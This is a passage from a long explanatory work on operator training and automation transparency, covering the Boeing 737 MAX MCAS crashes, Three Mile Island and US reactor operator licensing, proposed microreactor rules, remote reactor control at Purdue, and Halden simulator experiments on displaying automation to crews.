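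The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that turns with the airflow, on each side of the nose. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, explains that the two flight control computers alternated between flights, with only one running MCAS at a time and using only the vane on its own side. MCAS did not compare the two vanes' readings, so one faulty sensor was enough to activate it.

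Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS's nose-down trim with the switches on their control wheels, but this also reset MCAS. If the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, MCAS trimmed nose-down again. Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If a pilot trimmed only part of the way back, the aircraft was still trimmed too far nose-down when MCAS next activated, and the excess trim built up with each cycle.

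Boeing also changed a safeguard that 737 pilots were used to. On earlier models, pulling the column back cut off any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to disconnect the trim motor with two cutout switches beside the thrust levers. They then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

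### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one that read 21 degrees too high. The installation test did not reveal the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew used the cutout switches. After landing, they reported conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but they did not mention the switches or the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight. Engineers flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned a connector and released the aircraft.

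The captain the next morning was 31 and had about 6,000 flying hours, and the first officer was 41 and had about 5,200. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose wheel left the runway at 6:20 a.m. Warnings then appeared that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. At one point the captain's altimeter showed 340 feet and the first officer's showed 570. The bad vane had caused all of this, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct their pressure readings, but no message indicated a fault in the vane.

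The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. KNKT's investigators noted that the controller's figure almost certainly came from the aircraft's own transponder, so it was no more reliable than the cockpit displays. The captain asked for the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed but got no response.

At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds, moving the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 on a scale where 0 is fully nose-down. The captain called for the flaps again, then trimmed nose-up, but the aircraft was already descending fast and lost about 600 feet. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS for more than two minutes, but the crew had no way of knowing that. The flaps then came up again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed at 6:25:27.

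For the next five minutes, the captain countered almost every activation with enough nose-up trim to keep the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer took about a minute to find the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, then read it aloud while controllers repeatedly issued new headings. The checklist covered the airspeed messages but not the trim. At 6:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. Nothing in KNKT's account of the recording suggests that the captain explained how much he had been trimming.

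The first officer trimmed in short bursts, and the flight recorder shows the result:

| Local time | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim reading | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | not reported |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
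| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

The first officer twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging a block of altitude by radio, replied that it was OK. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the recording stopped eight seconds later.

The crew could notice the stabiliser moving because the column grew heavy and the trim wheels between the pilots turned. But an older function called Speed Trim turns the same wheels during ordinary climbs, so a moving wheel was not alarming in itself. The crew had no sign that a second function was at work, that it depended on one vane, or that it would start again five seconds after they stopped trimming.

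The pilots also lacked an alert that their manual described. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was meant to appear on every MAX when the angle-of-attack vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. The display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing noticed the mistake in 2017 and scheduled a correction for 2020. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a staff report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it.

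Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both judged that the missing alert was not a safety problem, and its procedure required no action from pilots. The alert might have mattered more to maintenance engineers. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance tasks for an angle-of-attack disagreement would have fixed the faults reported the night before, and without the alert, nothing directed the engineers to those tasks.

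### The second crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described repeated nose-down trim caused by a faulty angle-of-attack vane but did not name MCAS. It told pilots to set the stabilizer trim cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

On Ethiopian 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The captain's stick shaker started, and MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds once the flaps were up. The captain reversed only part of this trim. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, as the directive advised. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS activated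 again five seconds later. The crew had found the right switches and still lost control, so a written description of the failure had not prepared them well enough to handle it.

### Why pilots learned on a computer

The FAA sets a level of training for pilots who move between versions of an aircraft. Level B means instruction without a simulator, and the FAA estimated that its approved Level B course for the MAX would take about two hours on a computer.

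Boeing had made Level B a design objective years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that in 2011 the company agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. Committee staff put the potential cost at nearly $400 million, including aircraft Southwest only had an option to buy. In July 2014, two years before the FAA's provisional decision, Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. Simulators were also scarce. As late as January 2020, there were 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots.

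The training target influenced the design. Boeing decided against a synthetic airspeed display, an independent estimate of speed, partly because it might have led to simulator training. In 2013 the chief project engineer sent colleagues an email that listed MCAS among the risks to Level B, although he told the committee's staff in 2020 that he did not recall it being a concern. Also in 2013, employees described MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, and this description helped Boeing avoid closer scrutiny by the FAA, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote its report, which argues a case against Boeing, but on these points it relies largely on the company's own emails and contracts.

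In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to the low speeds at which airliners fly just after take-off. That same month its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and training, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about the extension. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year.

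### What the simulators and tests left out

Simulators for the older NG could not have prepared anyone for MCAS, because the NG did not have it. In May 2019 Boeing acknowledged that the software in the few MAX simulators could not reproduce some flight conditions, and it issued corrections. The main problem was that the simulated trim wheel, which pilots turn by hand, moved too easily when the aircraft was flying fast and badly out of trim. The Ethiopian crew faced these conditions after they used the cutout switches, so a pilot who had practised in one of these simulators might have expected the wheel to turn more easily than it did.

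Boeing's safety tests had a different gap because they did not simulate a faulty sensor. To classify the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation, Boeing's pilots flew an engineering simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. They felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. A faulty sensor would also have set off the stick shaker and made the speed and altitude readings disagree. The equipment could simulate these warnings, as KNKT's team later showed by recreating the full set in a Boeing engineering simulator.

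Boeing used these tests to rate the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted trim, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. The NTSB found that the crews of the two accident flights, and of the Lion Air flight the evening before the first accident, had not responded as Boeing assumed. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and "found this catastrophic", according to an internal email obtained by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

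The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it require manufacturers to consider every alert a fault would set off when predicting how pilots will react, develop validated methods for testing such predictions, and require displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report is therefore evidence about Boeing's predictions, not about how well the crews flew.

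### Two meanings of transparency

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses, which *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls "seeing-into" and "seeing-through". In the first sense, automation shows people its goals, activity and limits. In the second, it works so unobtrusively, like a phone network, that people seem to be dealing directly with the task. Forkner used the second sense in 2016 when he asked the FAA to let MCAS be removed from the manual on the grounds that it was transparent to the crew.

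Skraaning and colleagues interpret MCAS's invisibility to pilots as deliberate. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like the older aircraft, and it wrongly presumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot's help. It had considered a light for MCAS failure but combined it with the existing Speed Trim failure light. Even a separate light might not have come on during Lion Air 610, because MCAS was working as designed on a false reading. To give a useful warning, the aircraft would have had to compare the readings from its two vanes.

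Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should be visible. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without giving the driver an explanation and saves thousands of lives a year, and a cockpit that displayed every function would overload its pilots. They suggest that even an invisible MCAS might have been acceptable if it had used several consistent sensors. This seems right, but designers can hide a function safely only if its failure leaves the operator with nothing difficult to do. Boeing hid MCAS but relied on pilots to rescue the aircraft if it malfunctioned, which left them with the kind of leftover task Bainbridge described without telling them about it.

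### Changes before the MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, and the FAA lifted its grounding order that November. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and its trim is now limited so that a pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone. The "AOA DISAGREE" alert has to work on every aircraft.

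The FAA also required revised checklists and a simulator session that each pilot must complete before flying the MAX. In the session, pilots see MCAS operate during a stall exercise, deal with a runaway stabiliser, turn the trim wheel by hand, and take off with a false angle-of-attack reading and the confusing warnings it causes. European regulators added a way to silence a false stick shaker so that it would not keep distracting the crew.

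### Would better-trained crews have coped?

There is good evidence that the crews of the two crashed flights might have been able to recover. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another Lion Air crew stopped MCAS with the runaway stabiliser checklist without knowing that the function existed. When KNKT's team re-enacted the accident flight, they could control the aircraft as long as they kept trimming, and had no significant trouble if they left the flaps extended. In its 2022 comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB argued that the crew of flight 302 could have recovered by following existing procedures.

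Lion Air's training records also contained warning signs. Instructors had noted the first officer's difficulty controlling the aircraft manually in 2016, his misunderstanding of stall recovery in 2017 and his need for better situation awareness in 2018. The captain's record called for better teamwork. According to KNKT's findings, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, weaknesses in manual handling, checklists and communication had appeared in training and reappeared on the accident flight. The records were a kind of user profile that identified the right weaknesses, but investigators found no airline policy requiring action when a pilot passed a check overall despite falling short on one item.

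The successful crew's flight is weaker evidence than it first appears, because an off-duty third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the trim motor. When the captain switched the motor back on once, the problem returned almost immediately. KNKT's team found the airspeed checklist hard to get through even though they knew what was wrong before they started. After two full MCAS activations without any nose-up trim, one participant described the column as "too heavy".

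Pilots also learn to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement. MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed, so trimming seemed to work for a few seconds each time. As on Air France 447, the crew had been taught the procedure they needed, but the signs differed from those they had learned to associate with it. An instructor could have taught pilots to recognise this pattern in an afternoon, but only after Boeing had told airlines that MCAS existed.

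One crew did cope with the concealed function, so it is too strong to say that no training can make up for concealment. But better general training would only have made success more likely, and Boeing's safety case depended on ordinary crews succeeding almost every time. Comparing the two vanes would have prevented MCAS from activating on Lion Air 610, whoever was flying.

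## Nuclear reactor operators: licensing on a copy of the control room

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 led to the present US system for training and licensing reactor operators. The crew had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the fault they faced, a problem that recurred with the Boeing 737 MAX forty years later. The damaged unit, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was a pressurised-water reactor, in which pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid at more than 300 °C.

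### What the operators misread

Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps supplying the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and reactor water escaped through it. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had cut power to the valve's solenoid, commanding it to close.

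The operators had no direct reading of how much water covered the core. They judged it from the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure using a cushion of steam above the water. Emergency pumps had automatically started injecting water. But as the pressure fell, water surged up towards the open valve, and steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed more after it, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so about four and a half minutes into the accident, they stopped one injection pump and cut back the other.

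Two readings together would have shown the danger. The useful quantity is the subcooling margin, or how far the coolant is from boiling:

margin = boiling temperature at the current pressure − coolant temperature

At 150 bar, close to the plant's normal pressure, water boils at about 342 °C, so coolant at 305 °C is about 37 °C below boiling. At 90 bar, water boils at about 303 °C, so the same coolant boils. The panel showed temperature and pressure separately, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Two hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, a supervisor who had come in to help got the crew to close a second valve behind the stuck one. About half of the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside.

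### What their training left out

The President's Commission on the accident, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, reported that October. It found that inadequate training had contributed significantly to the accident, even though the training programme met the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Three Mile Island's candidates had scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing tests. A candidate could fail the part on emergency procedures and still pass on the overall average.

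The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, ran the simulator. Before the accident, its software could not produce a rising pressuriser level together with falling reactor pressure, so a crew could only have learned from it that a high level meant plenty of water. Its exercises at the time did not include accidents with several failures at once. The President's Commission also found that the simulator's console differed significantly from the real one and that the instructors did not know the plant's exact operating procedures.

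Babcock & Wilcox had seen operators make the same mistake before. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators cut back the injection as the level rose. The reactor was at low power and escaped damage. Engineers at the company urged it to send customers clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

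After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a display of the subcooling margin. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, such as a shrinking margin or a loss of cooling, so that a crew could begin protecting the core before knowing which component had failed. These procedures partly address the problem of unforeseen faults, because many different faults produce the same few threats to the core.

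### Keeping the copy accurate

The NRC had been slow to rely on simulators. Federal Register (2001) describes earlier doubts about the technology and the small number of simulators that copied a particular plant. In 1987 the NRC made a simulator part of every operating test. It also formalised a requirement that applicants first make five significant changes to power or reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die away) on the real plant.

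Since 2001, applicants have been able to make those changes on a simulator instead. Vick and Goodman's NRC slides on the change, *Implementation of 10 CFR 55.46 “Simulation Facilities”*, cite better technology and more than 14 years of successful use. This practical experience does not measure how well skills transfer from the simulator to the reactor.

Most plants use a "plant-referenced simulator", which connects a copy of one particular control room's consoles to a model of that plant. eCFR's *Simulation facilities* (10 CFR 55.46) requires the simulator to respond as the plant would in normal operation and in the accidents it was designed to simulate. If applicants use it for their reactivity changes, its physics model must match the plant's most recent fuel load, because fresh fuel changes how the core responds. The company must test the simulator throughout its life, correct any discrepancies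 it finds, and show NRC inspectors any test failures still uncorrected at examination time.

An industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, supplies the test methods. Companies used to run a quarter of a fixed set of tests each year. The NRC dropped that schedule in 2001, after the standard had moved to scenario-based testing, in which staff run the exercises they plan to use and check how the simulator behaves in each. Companies must also update the simulator to match changes to the real plant. The standard generally allows up to two years for this, and instructors must tell trainees about the differences in the meantime.

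For severe accidents, there may be no plant data for comparison. Under NRC guidance, experts should at least confirm that the main readings move in the right direction, that every expected alarm and automatic action occurs, and that no unexpected ones do. This check would catch many software errors, but it depends on the experts' understanding of the plant. In 1978, experts who expected the pressuriser level to fall with the pressure could have approved the simulator that misled Three Mile Island's crew.

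### An hour in the examination

An applicant for an operator's licence takes a written exam and an operating test. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the operating test consists of a walkthrough of the plant and a session in a simulator or, with special approval, on the plant itself. During the walkthrough, an examiner asks the applicant to perform or explain individual tasks, such as starting a pump from a local panel. In the simulator, applicants work as a crew, typically with a senior operator directing two others at the controls.

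This scenario is invented but follows the usual pattern of small failures leading to a large one. The crew takes over a reactor at 75% power with instructions to increase the power. One operator adjusts the control rods and the amount of neutron-absorbing boron in the coolant, while the other watches the turbine. The examiners look for whether the crew makes small, deliberate changes and checks the response after each one.

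Ten minutes later, a pressure sensor fails and reads too high. The control system responds by spraying cool water into the pressuriser's steam, so the real pressure drops. An operator has to compare the sensor with neighbouring sensors, recognise that it is wrong and close the spray valve by hand. The senior operator looks up how long the plant may run without that sensor. A feedwater pump then trips, and the crew has to reduce power quickly before the steam generators run low on water.

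In the main event, the remaining feedwater fails and the reactor shuts down. The relief valve sticks open, and the emergency injection pumps do not start automatically. The emergency procedure directs the crew to check whether injection is running, and an operator starts the pumps by hand. The pressuriser level rises, as it did in 1979. This time a display shows the crew the subcooling margin, and their procedure forbids cutting the injection until the margin is large enough. They trace the leak to the relief valve by the high temperature in its discharge pipe, and close the valve behind it.

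Starting injection and stopping the leak would be "critical tasks", which the examiners define in advance along with the conditions for success. Under the NRC's examination manual, NUREG-1021, examiners grade each applicant separately on competencies such as diagnosing events, using procedures, operating the controls and communicating. Each competency has several factors, marked from 1 to 3, and the passing average is 1.8. In a competency with three equally weighted factors, marks of 3, 2 and 1 average 2.0 and pass, while 3, 1 and 1 average about 1.7 and fail. An applicant who fails a critical task gets a 1 for the relevant factor. Clear communication cannot make up for poor operation of the controls, which corrects the averaging that the Kemeny Commission criticised.

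The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also require applicants to show that they can function within the control room team while following the plant's procedures and staying within the limits of its licence. A written exam would not reveal whether an operator who notices a leak tells the rest of the team.

The examination tests recognition better than Air France's airspeed exercise did, because applicants do not know which failures are coming. But they expect a failure perhaps every ten minutes, which nobody does on an ordinary night shift. A good examination result is therefore weak evidence of how soon the same person would notice a fault after months of steady running.

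### A licence tied to one plant

An operator's licence is a legally binding user profile. Under the definitions reproduced by FindLaw, an operator is an individual licensed to manipulate a facility's controls, and a licence may cover more than one facility if it identifies them all. An operator who moves to a different plant therefore has to qualify there, even if the reactors look alike. The licence also sets the holder's rank, with reactor operators handling the controls and senior operators allowed to direct others.

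The licence lasts six years, but to keep it active an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in a licensed position every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also need a medical examination every two years, and rules on drugs, alcohol and working hours govern their day-to-day fitness for work.

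Operators spend their shifts mostly monitoring, so the NRC also requires continuous retraining, called requalification. They take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every two years. Operators who fail are normally taken off licensed duties until they have retrained and completed a new test. The regulations list 27 operations and faults that operators must practise, 12 of them every year and the others over two years. The list includes loss of coolant, feedwater and electrical power, which most operators will never face at work. Many plants have five or six crews so that one can always be in training.

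Lion Air's training records showed weaknesses, but nobody was required to act on them. A reactor operator's failure changes what that operator may do, and the authority to operate depends on recent evidence from the same plant. The system is expensive because it requires a full copy of the control room and keeps perhaps a sixth of the operators in training at any time. Three Mile Island's operators had valid licences and good marks before the accident, but licensing covers only the abilities that examiners choose to test.

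### Rules for reactors that run themselves

A large plant can spread these costs over a thousand megawatts of electricity. A microreactor, which might power a mine or a military base, may produce only a few megawatts or less, and its developers want few or no operators on site. Microreactors are starting to appear. *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (Patel, 2026) reports that four advanced test reactors authorised by the US Department of Energy had started a self-sustaining chain reaction by 4 July 2026.

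The NRC has written two new sets of rules for designs unlike today's plants. It affirmed the final version of the first, Part 53, on 25 March 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*), and companies may choose it instead of the older rules. The version proposed in October 2024 would let developers justify their own staffing plans instead of following a fixed table. If a plant could protect the public without any operator action, its owner would train and test "generally licensed" operators under a programme approved by the NRC, and the agency would no longer examine each person. The proposal kept simulators for training and testing.

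The second set, Part 57, is for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The proposal appeared on 1 May 2026, and an executive order set a deadline of 23 November for the final rule. Part 57 was still a proposal on 22 October, when the NRC finalised a different regulation, which ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls the first major reactor rule completed under that order. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules for new era* notes that Part 57 has no force until the NRC finalises it.

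To qualify, a developer would have to show that an accident would expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The average American receives about that much from all sources in a year and a half. The reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

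The NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants propose remote or autonomous operation, with staffing and qualifications adjusted to the smaller role of operators. Targeted inspections would replace full-time resident inspectors. Where safety does not depend on operator action, a company could design its own programme for keeping staff fit for duty.

The NRC's full proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), treats remote staff as responsible for the plant. Directing work on safety-significant equipment from a remote centre would count towards limits on working hours, as it would on site. Supervisors could check a worker for fatigue by video only if a trained person were beside the worker.

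Existing rules let a company ask to use something other than a full copy of the control room, so a microreactor controlled from two screens would not need a room full of panels. A harder problem for new designs is that the first reactor of its kind has no operating history against which to check the simulator. Engineers have to compare the simulator with predictions instead, and if those come from the same physics model as the simulator, both will contain the same mistakes. Early test reactors could therefore be valuable for training as well as for design, if their owners record faults and shutdowns in enough detail to correct the simulators.

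### Purdue's remote-control test

In July 2026 engineers reported controlling a real reactor remotely. The reactor, PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana, has digital controls and a digital twin. It produces only enough power to run about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a link between the reactor at Purdue, the laboratory's supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud centre in Virginia. Software calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor. The team began with an ordinary control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error, in this case in a physics simulation. The system held the power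 steady and reduced small fluctuations without anyone on site moving the rods by hand.

The reactor's safety systems were not part of the experiment and could override it. Federal rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running, so someone at Purdue was presumably supervising. The laboratory's account does not describe that person's role or give figures for the fluctuations, and the team did not report testing a lost connection, a false sensor reading or a human takeover.

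The test shows that remote software can make fine adjustments to a real reactor through a long chain of computers. It offers little evidence about emergencies, mainly because PUR-1 is so small. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's previous power. At Three Mile Island that was roughly 170 megawatts, which is why the crew's mistake about the water level mattered. At PUR-1, which runs at 10 kilowatts, it is about 600 watts.

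*GURU*, a developer's paper by Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar division of authority for larger systems. Learned models suggest actions, a rules engine checks them against fixed limits, validated physics software decides, and a person can override the result. The developer, MSBAI, has measured parts of this design on aerodynamic simulations and satellite tracking, but several parts needed for reactor control are still research targets. A layer that can refuse unsafe commands protects against bad suggestions from the AI, but it does not maintain the skills of the person who can override it.

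### AI in the training simulator

Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* describes a partnership announced in October 2026 between Nuclearn, an AI company, and GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear simulators. The AI would let instructors write scenarios in ordinary language, get automatic summaries of a crew's performance, set quizzes adapted to each trainee and generate explanations of the plant's physics during a session. Nuclearn also plans decision support for operators and a sandbox for trying out changes to a plant.

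The announcement describes plans and gives no results on trainees' performance, the accuracy of the summaries or instructors' time. Faster scenario writing could help with the staleness that Air France and Airbus managers described, since instructors could produce more variations than crews can memorise. But an unusual combination of faults may push the simulator beyond the conditions its engineers have tested. Each generated scenario would need the same expert checks as one written by hand, which could use up much of the time saved.

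Automatic summaries are easier to test than adaptive quizzes. Several experienced instructors could grade recorded sessions without seeing the software's summaries, and researchers could then check whether the software disagrees with the instructors more than they disagree with each other. Testing the quizzes would require comparing groups of trainees, then giving them an unfamiliar simulator scenario some months later. Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent calls simulators one of the richest sources of plant-specific data for AI. But an AI trained on the 1978 simulator would have learned the same false rule about the pressuriser as the crew did, and might have explained it fluently.

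### Fewer operators or practised crews

Three Mile Island is often cited as a reason to have better crews, but it is also a reason to rely on them less. The emergency cooling system started injecting water automatically, and the operators cut it back. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if they had left the system on. A reactor that cools itself without pumps or valves gives operators fewer chances to make that mistake. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57*, an advocate's account of the proposal, argues that regulation should match the actual risk. There is a good case for lighter rules for a small reactor that cannot expose its neighbours to a serious dose.

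The other argument for remote operation is cost. Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads the research at PUR-1, suggests in Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* that staff in a distant control room could monitor several reactors at once. Sharing operators between reactors has a precedent, though not a remote one. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan by NuScale, a developer of small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 units from one control room. NuScale had tested crews on a simulator of the whole plant, including events that affected several units. These tests support the plan far better than an argument from the design alone would, because they measured people doing the proposed job.

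Remote supervision adds problems that NuScale's crews did not have. The connection can fail or be attacked, and staff in a distant centre cannot walk over to a valve or smell burning. Identical reactors may also fail together. Grosvenor and colleagues cite operating experience in which the main concern for common-cause failures in digital controls is software faults shared by every copy. A supervisor who can easily manage one troubled reactor among ten might then have to manage all ten at once.

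Bainbridge argued that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, and this applies strongly to a microreactor that needs a person to intervene only once in several years. Its supervisor would have to get nearly all their practice in simulator sessions, and the number of shifts they had worked would be almost useless as a measure of readiness. The saving in staff is therefore smaller than it appears wherever the safety case still depends on someone intervening. Experiments with reactor crews, including those at Halden in Norway, can help establish how well people intervene.

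It is sensible to require practised crews only where public safety depends on what operators do, including their mistakes. A developer who wants to drop these crews should first show that the reactor stays safe through its design accidents with no human action and the remote connection lost. The developer should then repeat the test with a confused operator doing the most harmful thing the controls allow. Three Mile Island might have passed the first test for some time with its injection pumps running, but it would have failed the second within hours. A plant that passes both tests can reasonably operate with a small remote staff, whose simulator practice can focus on protecting the equipment and restarting it safely. A plant that fails either test still needs a crew that has recently practised for the failure and is close enough to act.

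## The Halden experiments: what reactor crews need to see of their automation

Researchers in Halden, Norway, have spent decades studying the people who run nuclear power stations, although Norway has never had one. Their laboratory, HAMMLAB, belongs to the Institute for Energy Technology, and regulators and power companies from many countries share its costs through an OECD project. Its full-scope simulators model an entire plant, as licensing simulators do, but the control room consists mostly of computer screens, so researchers can change what operators see between experiments. One simulator, NORS, is based on a pressurised-water reactor in Finland, and another, HAMBO, on a boiling-water reactor in Sweden. Licensed crews come to Halden and work through leaks, failed pumps and stuck valves. Plant experts decide in advance what a good crew should do in each scenario, then score the crews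 against that. The experiments usually have few crews because each visit takes several operators away from their plant.

### Showing the automation inside the plant

Much of a reactor's automation is in small devices that operators rarely think about. A 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists five kinds. Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the plant's present state. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections act when a value threatens safety. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence. If a pump doesn't respond when an operator tries to start it, the pump may be broken or an interlock may be blocking it, and an ordinary display may not show which.

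*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments on whether licensed crews benefit from seeing what automation is doing. In two of them, the displays showed the activity of five kinds of device, and the crews performed better, as the theory of transparency predicts. In the third, a software "agent" controlled the plant by carrying out the steps of the operating procedures, and the crew could follow it on separate displays dedicated to it. Showing more of the agent's activity did not bring the same benefits.

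This last experiment appears to be one Halden ran on HAMBO in 2009. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the automation in that study took the plant from a cold start to 50% power and monitored for basic deviations, and the crew stepped in when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. The researchers also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.

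One plausible explanation for the difference is that a display of an interlock gives operators information they already want, where they are already looking. With a display of an agent, the crew also has to follow the agent's current step, reasons and plans, which takes attention from the plant. But the agent experiment differed from the earlier two in the type of automation, in where the information appeared and probably in how familiar the crews were with it, so the results cannot show which of these mattered. A clearer test would keep the agent and move its information into the ordinary plant displays. Until someone runs that test, Skraaning and Jamieson have good reason to warn designers against assuming that what works for a valve controller also works for an agent.

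### The agent transparency model

The best-known guide to what an agent should show is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for military command and control. Its three levels follow the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 shows what the agent is doing and its goal. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and Level 3 adds what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. For an agent draining a tank, Level 1 would show the open drain valve and the target water level. Level 2 would explain that the next step of the procedure requires a lower water level and that the other drain is out of service. Level 3 would add a forecast that the water will reach the target level in ten minutes and a warning that the flow meter is unreliable.

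Experimenters usually compare a display that has only Level 1 with displays that add the higher levels. If the model is right, each addition should help the operator. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed these tests in their 2020 report for the US Department of Energy and found that the results did not form a consistent pattern:

| Expected benefit | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Better task performance | Sometimes as predicted, but performance did not always improve from one level to the next |
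| Workload | Mostly weak and statistically insignificant effects; one experiment found large effects on some parts of workload only |
| More appropriate trust | Convincing in some experiments, limited to particular blocks of trials in others |
| Better situation awareness | Small effects in one experiment, none in another; several did not report it |

Their more serious objection is that designers put similar information at different levels in different interfaces, and sometimes repeated it at two levels of the same interface. If one team's Level 2 contains what another team calls Level 3, a disagreement between their results is weak evidence about the model. All the tests also involved military decision aids, usually for supervising robots or uncrewed vehicles.

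Some later work is more favourable. Van de Merwe's dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024) tested transparency in automated collision avoidance for ships and found effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on mental workload. SAT is still a useful checklist for designers who might otherwise forget to show uncertainty. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that operators do better with each added level, and the agent experiment at Halden is another reason to doubt it.

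### The lumberjack model

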